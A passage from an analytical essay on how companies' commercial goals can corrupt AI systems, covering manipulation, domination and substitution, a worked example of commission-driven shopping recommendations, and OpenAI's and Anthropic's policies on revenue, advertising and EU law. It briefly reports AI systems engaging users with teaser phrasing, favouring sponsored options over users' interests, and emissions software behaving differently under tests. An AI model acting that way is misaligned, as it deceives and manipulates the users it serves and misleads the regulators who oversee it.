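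Substitution often involves deception, which Susser and colleagues count as a form of manipulation. They call advertisements that look like ordinary users' posts a kind of Trojan horse. But substitution can also be unintentional. The well-meaning platform in the inconsistent-preferences model substitutes viewing time for what users value, though it may believe it is serving them. The charge of substitution also differs from that of domination, since a company can substitute its own reason for the public's even if courts can punish the company.

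A product that serves its users because doing so is profitable does nothing wrong by this standard. The charge applies only where the two reasons diverge and people cannot tell which one prevails. It also depends on what the product appears to be, based on such things as its name, advertising or an official certificate. The charge does not apply to a vending machine that sells only its owner's brands, because the machine does not appear to compare drinks. Nor would it apply to an assistant that openly recommended only its sponsors' flights. Disclosure has to work, however, and many participants in the e-book experiment failed to spot the promoted books despite a "Sponsored" label.

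### The train passenger

An ordinary train journey is a good counterexample to all three charges. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that train passengers plan to reach a place by a certain time, and do so even though they cannot choose the route or the speed. The operator chooses these, partly for business reasons. It may run few trains late at night because they lose money. The passenger's movements therefore respond to commercial goals that she may know nothing about, yet nobody says the railway has manipulated her. If a maker's hidden reasons were enough to corrupt control, passengers would lack proper control over every such journey.

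One difference is that the railway tells passengers what the train will do, though not why. A passenger can plan around an 18:04 train without knowing why it leaves then. A system that adapts to each user has no published schedule, so the maker's goals become one of the best clues to how it will behave. Susser and colleagues stress that digital platforms adjust in real time to what they have learned about a person. The railway set its timetable before the passenger decided to travel, whereas the companion app sent its teaser because the user had said goodbye.

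The passenger can also refuse, by staying at home or getting off at the next stop. Software users can usually refuse too, at least formally. Ericson, Carli and colleagues, in *AI Policy for Whom?*, argue that the complexity of AI systems, opaque data flows and unequal power make meaningful consent nearly impossible. Their claim is about consent to the use of personal data, and it would be too strong for a simple feature like autoplay, which a viewer can understand and switch off. It is more plausible where people would have to understand a system's training to know what they were refusing.

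Refusing to take the train is easier when there are alternatives, such as a bus or a car. Where there are none, the counterexample is much weaker. If a village depends on a single line that the operator may close at will, the villagers have good reason to feel at the company's mercy, even if the trains are punctual. Public control over fares and services can make this dependence acceptable. The train example therefore does not refute the charge of domination, but it shows that dependence alone is not enough for domination.

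Control depends most on whether the passenger's own plan is still carried out. A train passenger gives up the proximal choices about route and speed, and in return the train takes her where she wants to go. But a plan usually includes more than a destination, such as a price or an arrival time. A sponsored flight gets the traveller to her destination at nearly twice the price, and a taxi that makes a paid detour gets its passenger home later than she wanted.

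A train passenger who falls asleep will miss her station, much as a Netflix viewer who falls asleep gets another episode. We do not blame the railway, because holding the train for her would disrupt everyone else's plans. Netflix cannot give this reason to someone watching alone. Passengers have no say over the route largely because they share the train, so a product that serves one person at a time needs another justification for overriding that person's plan.

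Small changes to the railway bring the charges back one at a time:

| Change to the railway | What the passenger loses | Charge that applies |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket app learns when she is tired and uses those moments to tempt her into extra trips, without her noticing | A decision based on her own reasons | Manipulation |
| The line is her only way to the hospital, and the operator may turn anyone away without giving a reason | The assurance that she can travel tomorrow | Domination |
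| The operator runs the trains slowly to sell more coffee and blames the signals | A true account of why she is late | Substitution |

In the second case, she may reach the hospital on time every day and the charge still applies.

### Control by someone in particular

One would naturally say that the passenger controls her journey, at least in part, but not the train. The driver and operator control the train, as does the government through safety law. Asking whether the train is "under human control" doesn't specify whose control is meant.

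*Principles into Practice* explains control in terms of an agent who intends a thing to behave in a certain way and can make it do so. A user who does not know that a device has an off switch does not control it, even though another user who knows about the switch does. Similarly, if two viewers use the same software but only one has found the autoplay setting, only that viewer controls whether the next episode starts by itself. Control is thus a relation between a person, a system and some aspect of the system's behavior.

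Under the original theory, control seems to require only that a system respond to the relevant reasons of some human. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio are closer to the relational view when they ask what it takes for a system to be under the control of "given agents". The two approaches are compatible, because some human controls a system whenever a particular human does. Knowing that such a person exists may be enough if the worry is that nobody will be responsible for what a weapon does, but it does not tell a user whether she is in control herself.

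Control has to belong to someone, even if that someone is a society acting through its laws. One might object that a system can respond to agent-neutral reasons, so control need not belong to anyone in particular. But the imaginary car that always does the right thing, whatever anyone wants, behaves well without being controlled.

Once we specify whose control we mean, many cases of "corrupted" control are ordinary control by the maker. The department that developed Volkswagen's diesel engines firmly controlled the cars. Owners controlled the steering and speed but not the emissions system, and regulators controlled emissions only during tests on rollers. An inspector who asked only whether a human was in control would have had no reason to object to the emissions software.

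Whether the maker's control is also corrupt depends on whether the maker was supposed to exercise it on someone else's behalf. A judge who takes money to decide a case is corrupt because she holds her office for the public, while a merchant who sells to the highest bidder is not. An assistant that chooses a flight is making the traveller's decision for her, and a certified engine is supposed to keep to a limit that exists to protect the public. If the maker decides by its own commission or sales instead, its control is corrupt. The charge fits autoplay less well, because Netflix sells entertainment and never undertook to protect its viewers' sleep. It fits better when a company offers a chatbot as an adviser or a friend, because that implies some commitment to the user's interests.

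## Ways to limit the influence of commercial goals

If a system that makes decisions for someone should not decide by what its maker earns, there has to be a rule about what the maker's earnings may influence. Most proposals resemble one of four rules:

- The exclusion rule keeps commercial goals out of the system's decisions altogether.
- The tie-breaking rule lets them settle a choice only between options that are equally good for the user.
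- The consent rule lets them influence a choice if the maker discloses this and the user accepts it.
- The legality rule lets them influence any choice, as long as the maker obeys the law.

### One purchase under each rule

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant to find her a vacuum cleaner, and the assistant's maker earns a commission from the seller. In the invented figures below, a vacuum cleaner's worth is the most she would pay for it if she knew everything about it, and her gain is that amount minus the price.

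| Vacuum cleaner | Worth to her | Price | Her gain | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $160 | $100 | $60 | $2 |
| Birch | $170 | $110 | $60 | $8 |
| Cedar | $180 | $130 | $50 | $15 |
| Dogwood | $185 | $180 | $5 | $30 |
| Elm (refurbished, but sold as new) | $90 | $190 | −$100 | $50 |

Each rule leads to a different recommendation:

| Rule | Recommendation | Her gain | Maker's income |
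|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Alder or Birch, by coin toss | $60 | $5 on average |
| Tie-breaking | Birch | $60 | $8 |
| Consent | Cedar, on the terms described below | $50 | $15 |
| Legality | Dogwood | $5 | $30 |

Tie-breaking earns the maker $3 more than exclusion and costs the shopper nothing. Under the legality rule, the assistant cannot recommend Elm, because selling a refurbished machine as new is fraud. It can recommend Dogwood, which costs her $55 compared with Birch and earns the maker only $22 more.

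The result of the consent rule depends on what she agrees to. Suppose the maker offers a free version of the assistant that may recommend a product that pays the maker more, as long as this leaves her at most $10 worse off. The maker also sells a version without that condition. If she takes the free version, she gets Cedar and gives up $10, which may be a good deal if the paid version costs more than that. But if the terms say only that the maker "may earn a commission", her acceptance would also cover Dogwood, and it would be hard to say that she had agreed to lose $55.

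A patient maker might avoid the legality rule for business reasons. Dogwood pays $30 and Birch $8, so tie-breaking earns the maker more only if satisfied shoppers make almost four times as many purchases. That is possible when shoppers can tell good advice from bad, but a shopper who never learns about Birch has no reason to leave.

It is also easy to apply the tie-breaking rule too broadly. If the assistant can estimate gains only to within about $10, the maker can honestly say that Birch and Cedar are tied, and the assistant will then choose Cedar. Under the exclusion rule, the same imprecision might also lead the assistant to choose Cedar, but the errors would not consistently favour the maker.

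The exclusion rule has a different loophole, because the maker also decides which products the assistant compares. If the maker lists only products that pay a commission of at least $10, the assistant will recommend Cedar even though it ignores commissions when choosing. To work, the rule must therefore cover the catalogue, the training objective and the default settings as well as the final choice.

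### Loyalty to the user

People who consult a doctor or a lawyer generally assume that the adviser is acting for them. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner argue that people should be able to assume the same of AI systems. They call a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose those that remain, and put users' interests first.

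Aguirre and his co-authors consider ways to achieve this, from market forces to strict regulation. They expect loyal products to appeal to customers and so have a competitive advantage. The vacuum cleaner example suggests that this advantage will be small where customers can't judge the advice. For the same reason, the law does not rely on competition alone to keep lawyers loyal.

A system that is loyal to its user can still harm other people. A self-driving car that always protected its passenger, for example, could endanger cyclists. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, therefore defines alignment as a relation between the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, such as the developer over the user or the user over society.

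On this definition, a system can do exactly what its maker wants and still be misaligned, as Volkswagen's emissions software was. Many engineers call a system misaligned only if it departs from its designers' intentions, so they would not have applied the word to that software. The word "disproportionately" in the definition allows commercial goals some influence. Recommending Dogwood is clearly disproportionate and recommending Birch is not, but people could reasonably disagree about Cedar.

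### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then rules that OpenAI can adjust for a particular product, then instructions from developers (businesses that build products on its models), and then instructions from users. The ranking depends on who gives an instruction, so a firm cannot gain priority by describing its aim in more general terms, which it could do on the proximity scale.

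OpenAI applies the exclusion rule to its own income in one of its fixed rules, which forbids models to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". The company added this rule in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In the accompanying example, a user on the free plan is short of money and wonders whether to upgrade. The model should compare the plans and tell her that the free one may be enough. It may recommend a paid plan only if that clearly fits her needs.

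The rule does not exclude the income of OpenAI's business customers. In another example, a shop instructs its assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers back to its own products, and OpenAI wants the model to comply. That seems reasonable in a shop, where customers know whose assistant they are talking to. OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors.

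Anthropic takes a similar approach in its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude. The company does not want Claude to value Anthropic's commercial success for its own sake. Claude should weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its behaviour could cause Anthropic, but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. If it would help a journalist with a critical story about another firm, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does for users but may not make it act against them.

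Neither company excludes commercial goals completely, since avoiding liability is itself a commercial goal. OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its aims, although *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these aims serve to clarify ambiguous rules and are not direct instructions to the model. This exception is easy to defend when the company fears a lawsuit from someone the model has hurt, but harder to defend if it makes a chatbot withhold useful medical information to protect the company.

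### Two policies on advertising

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, advertisers' influence on its answers, and product placements that users did not ask for. In the company's example, when a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertising would look for the cause, while one with advertising would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic thinks that even clearly separate advertisements would give it an incentive to keep people in the chat, and that such incentives tend to grow once they become part of revenue targets. Claude may still help people shop, but only when they ask.

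Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, and concludes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". That goes too far. Keeping ads out of Claude removes the advertiser's interest, but a company that sells subscriptions also profits when people buy a more expensive one.

OpenAI says in *ChatGPT లో ప్రకటనలను పరీక్షించడం* (2026) that it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, and promises that they will not influence ChatGPT's answers. They appear in a separate, labelled space, and only to adults on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to advertisements, and keeps them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. Free users can turn them off, but they then get fewer messages a day.

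The policy thus excludes commercial goals from the answers and relies on something like consent for the advertising space. The consent is fairly meaningful, since users can see the advertisements and have a free alternative. The revenue also helps pay for a service that people who cannot afford a subscription can use, which is a public benefit to weigh against the influence of advertisers.

OpenAI's advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October the advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In September the company began to test "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as agents that a business sponsors and that users can talk to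 after clicking an advertisement. Anthropic's prediction that advertising would expand has come true at OpenAI. Its warning that boundaries would blur is harder to assess, because a sponsored agent puts a commercial goal inside a conversation, but only after the user has chosen to enter it.

### From a promise to a model's behaviour

OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. It says models can fall short because training may lag behind the rules or accidentally teach something that conflicts with them, or because a model may behave well in training for reasons that fail in new situations.

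In the March 2026 post, OpenAI says its rule on revenue also covers "non-beneficial time-on-site", a phrase absent from the October 2025 version. Nine days before that post, by its own account, OpenAI had updated a ChatGPT model to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". So the model had been using much the same device as the companion apps that kept users from leaving. OpenAI does not explain why the model used such phrasing, which may have been another side effect of training on what users like.

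Studies of sponsored recommendations are less relevant to the promise than they seem. In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiment, the commercial goal came from the instructions of the business using the model, and OpenAI lets businesses promote their own products. GPT-5.1's answers may conflict with other parts of the Model Spec, such as its rules on honesty, but they don't show that the model was pursuing revenue for OpenAI. A direct test would be to ask the model for advice that affects OpenAI's income, such as whether to choose ChatGPT or a rival, and compare its answers with its advice about two companies in which OpenAI has no stake. Kran and colleagues ran a similar test of brand bias, but the models they tested were older than the promise.

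The promise that advertising does not affect answers is harder to test. OpenAI has designed the system that selects advertisements to run separately from the one that writes replies, so a delay in one does not hold up the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that the advertising system runs auctions and uses its own language model to work out what the user wants over several messages. If the design works as OpenAI describes it, an advertiser cannot pay to change a reply. But a company could still favour versions of its model that lead to longer conversations, because these leave more room for advertisements. Ruling this out would require knowing how OpenAI chooses which version to release.

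In March OpenAI reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads. This is evidence about how people react to the advertisements, but it is weak evidence about hidden influence, which most people in the e-book experiment did not notice.

The same gap between a promise and its effect can arise when an assistant spends the user's money. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, ChatGPT Wallet has let an agent make purchases since November 2026, once the user has approved the merchant, the items and the total. This approval would stop an agent from buying a different vacuum cleaner than the user approved or paying more than she agreed to, but a shopper who approves Dogwood at $180 still doesn't know that Birch would have suited her better.

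### European law

The legality rule is stricter in some countries than in others. Several European Union laws limit how far a commercial goal may shape what people see and choose.

European consumer law bans search results that conceal payments for a higher ranking, and a higher commission can count as such a payment. If the ban covers a shopping assistant's recommendations, as seems likely, the maker would have to disclose that it ranked Dogwood first because of the commission. It would not need the shopper's agreement, which the consent rule also requires.

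The Digital Services Act of 2022 applies to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store and publish what other people provide. Article 25 forbids them to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, for example by making it harder to cancel a service than to sign up. The article does not apply to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. It also does not apply to Netflix's autoplay, because Netflix offers its own catalogue. This gap helps explain why the European Commission has proposed separate rules for such features.

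The same act gives users some choice over recommender systems. Platforms must explain the main criteria they use to rank content and any options users have for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of their recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which is the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things like their interests or behaviour. The act does not require this version to be the default, and a feed without profiling may be no closer to what users would want on reflection.

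The AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers systems that have this effect unintentionally, which avoids some of the difficulty of proving what a company wanted. However, it applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Losing $55 on a vacuum cleaner probably isn't significant harm. The lawmakers also say in the preamble that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

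### Who decides which reasons are relevant

To apply any of the four rules, someone must first decide what is good for the user. Even a maker that obeyed the exclusion rule perfectly would still have chosen what to count. The figures for the vacuum cleaners, for instance, leave out noise that bothers the neighbours and whether anyone can repair the machine.

In *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, Kuilman (2025) argues that tracking depends on relevance, which "is not a given". A designer cannot foresee every stakeholder, value and fact that will matter. Kuilman therefore wants people to be able to contest a system throughout its life, so that their ideas about what is relevant can change how it works. If the neighbours complained about the noise, the assistant's designers would have to consider adding noise to the comparison, even if no shopper had asked about it.

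Timing matters because widely used technology becomes hard to change. Kuilman compares this to a snowball that picks up more snow as it rolls. Society builds policies and institutions around a technology, as it has around cars, until people take it for granted and stop debating it. One remedy is to limit how many people may use a system. That would conflict with a maker's wish for market share, and it might deprive people of something useful.

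Kuilman also doubts that tracing can rest only on who caused an outcome and who knew what. Designers cannot know everything that will go wrong, and users are invited, not forced, to act in certain ways. Deciding who is responsible therefore also requires moral criteria. In the Dutch summary, Kuilman suggests that responsibility for technology's influence on users seems to lie most with those who profit from it. If so, a commercial goal would help identify who has to answer for an influence.

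Individual complaints may not be enough when the harm to each person is small. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, propose that the public should be able to challenge companies' decisions about AI collectively. They draw on Philip Pettit's political theory, in which citizens can use courts and ombudsmen to contest decisions that do not track the public interest. They identify three requirements:

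- People need the capability to organise, so that they can pool money and expertise and turn scattered experiences into demands.
- There must be a separation of powers, so that those who run a system do not also judge the complaints about it.
- Critics need information that does not come only from the company.

AI companies have already invited the public to take part. Anthropic, for example, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. Cohen and Suzor object that the company usually decides which questions to ask in these exercises and what to do with the answers, and it may leave out questions that threaten its business. It might ask participants how politely an assistant should recommend a product, but not about the commission on the sale. Votes and A/B tests also show only what most people prefer, so they can hide harm to a minority.

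In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues for extending democratic control further. Experts and interest groups currently settle many political questions about AI in technical standards and professional codes. In the stronger version of the proposal, citizens would also decide whether to allow AI in a particular field, for instance through citizens' assemblies. They would not supervise every technical decision, because that would take far too many resources. Applied to commercial goals, this suggests that an assembly should not choose individual products, such as vacuum cleaners, but could decide that shopping assistants may follow the consent rule while assistants that give medical advice must follow the exclusion rule.

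### When a firm writes its own limits

Critics of corporate promises object that a firm can remove a limit it has set for itself. OpenAI regularly revises the Model Spec, most recently in August 2026, though it announced no change to the rule on revenue. Anthropic promises only to be open about its reasons if it reconsiders its policy on advertising. On the republican view of domination, both companies' users still depend on the firms' goodwill.

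OpenAI replies that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature" and that any change to published rules has to be explicit. With the March post it released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the rules as possible, and it reports that its models have followed the rules more closely over time. Outsiders can write their own tests. A published promise can also have legal force. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can treat breaking one as a deceptive practice.

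The reply works better for promises about what a model tells people than for promises about why it behaves as it does. Anyone can pretend to be short of money, ask ChatGPT whether to upgrade, and compare the answer with the rule, but nobody outside OpenAI can find out whether ChatGPT's answers would be different if OpenAI earned nothing from advertising.

To check those promises, independent auditors would need access to the records in which the company compares versions of its models. There would also need to be a penalty for misleading the auditors, like the one in British law for giving false safety information about self-driving cars. The company could still choose its own limits, but the auditors could also judge whether it had kept them.
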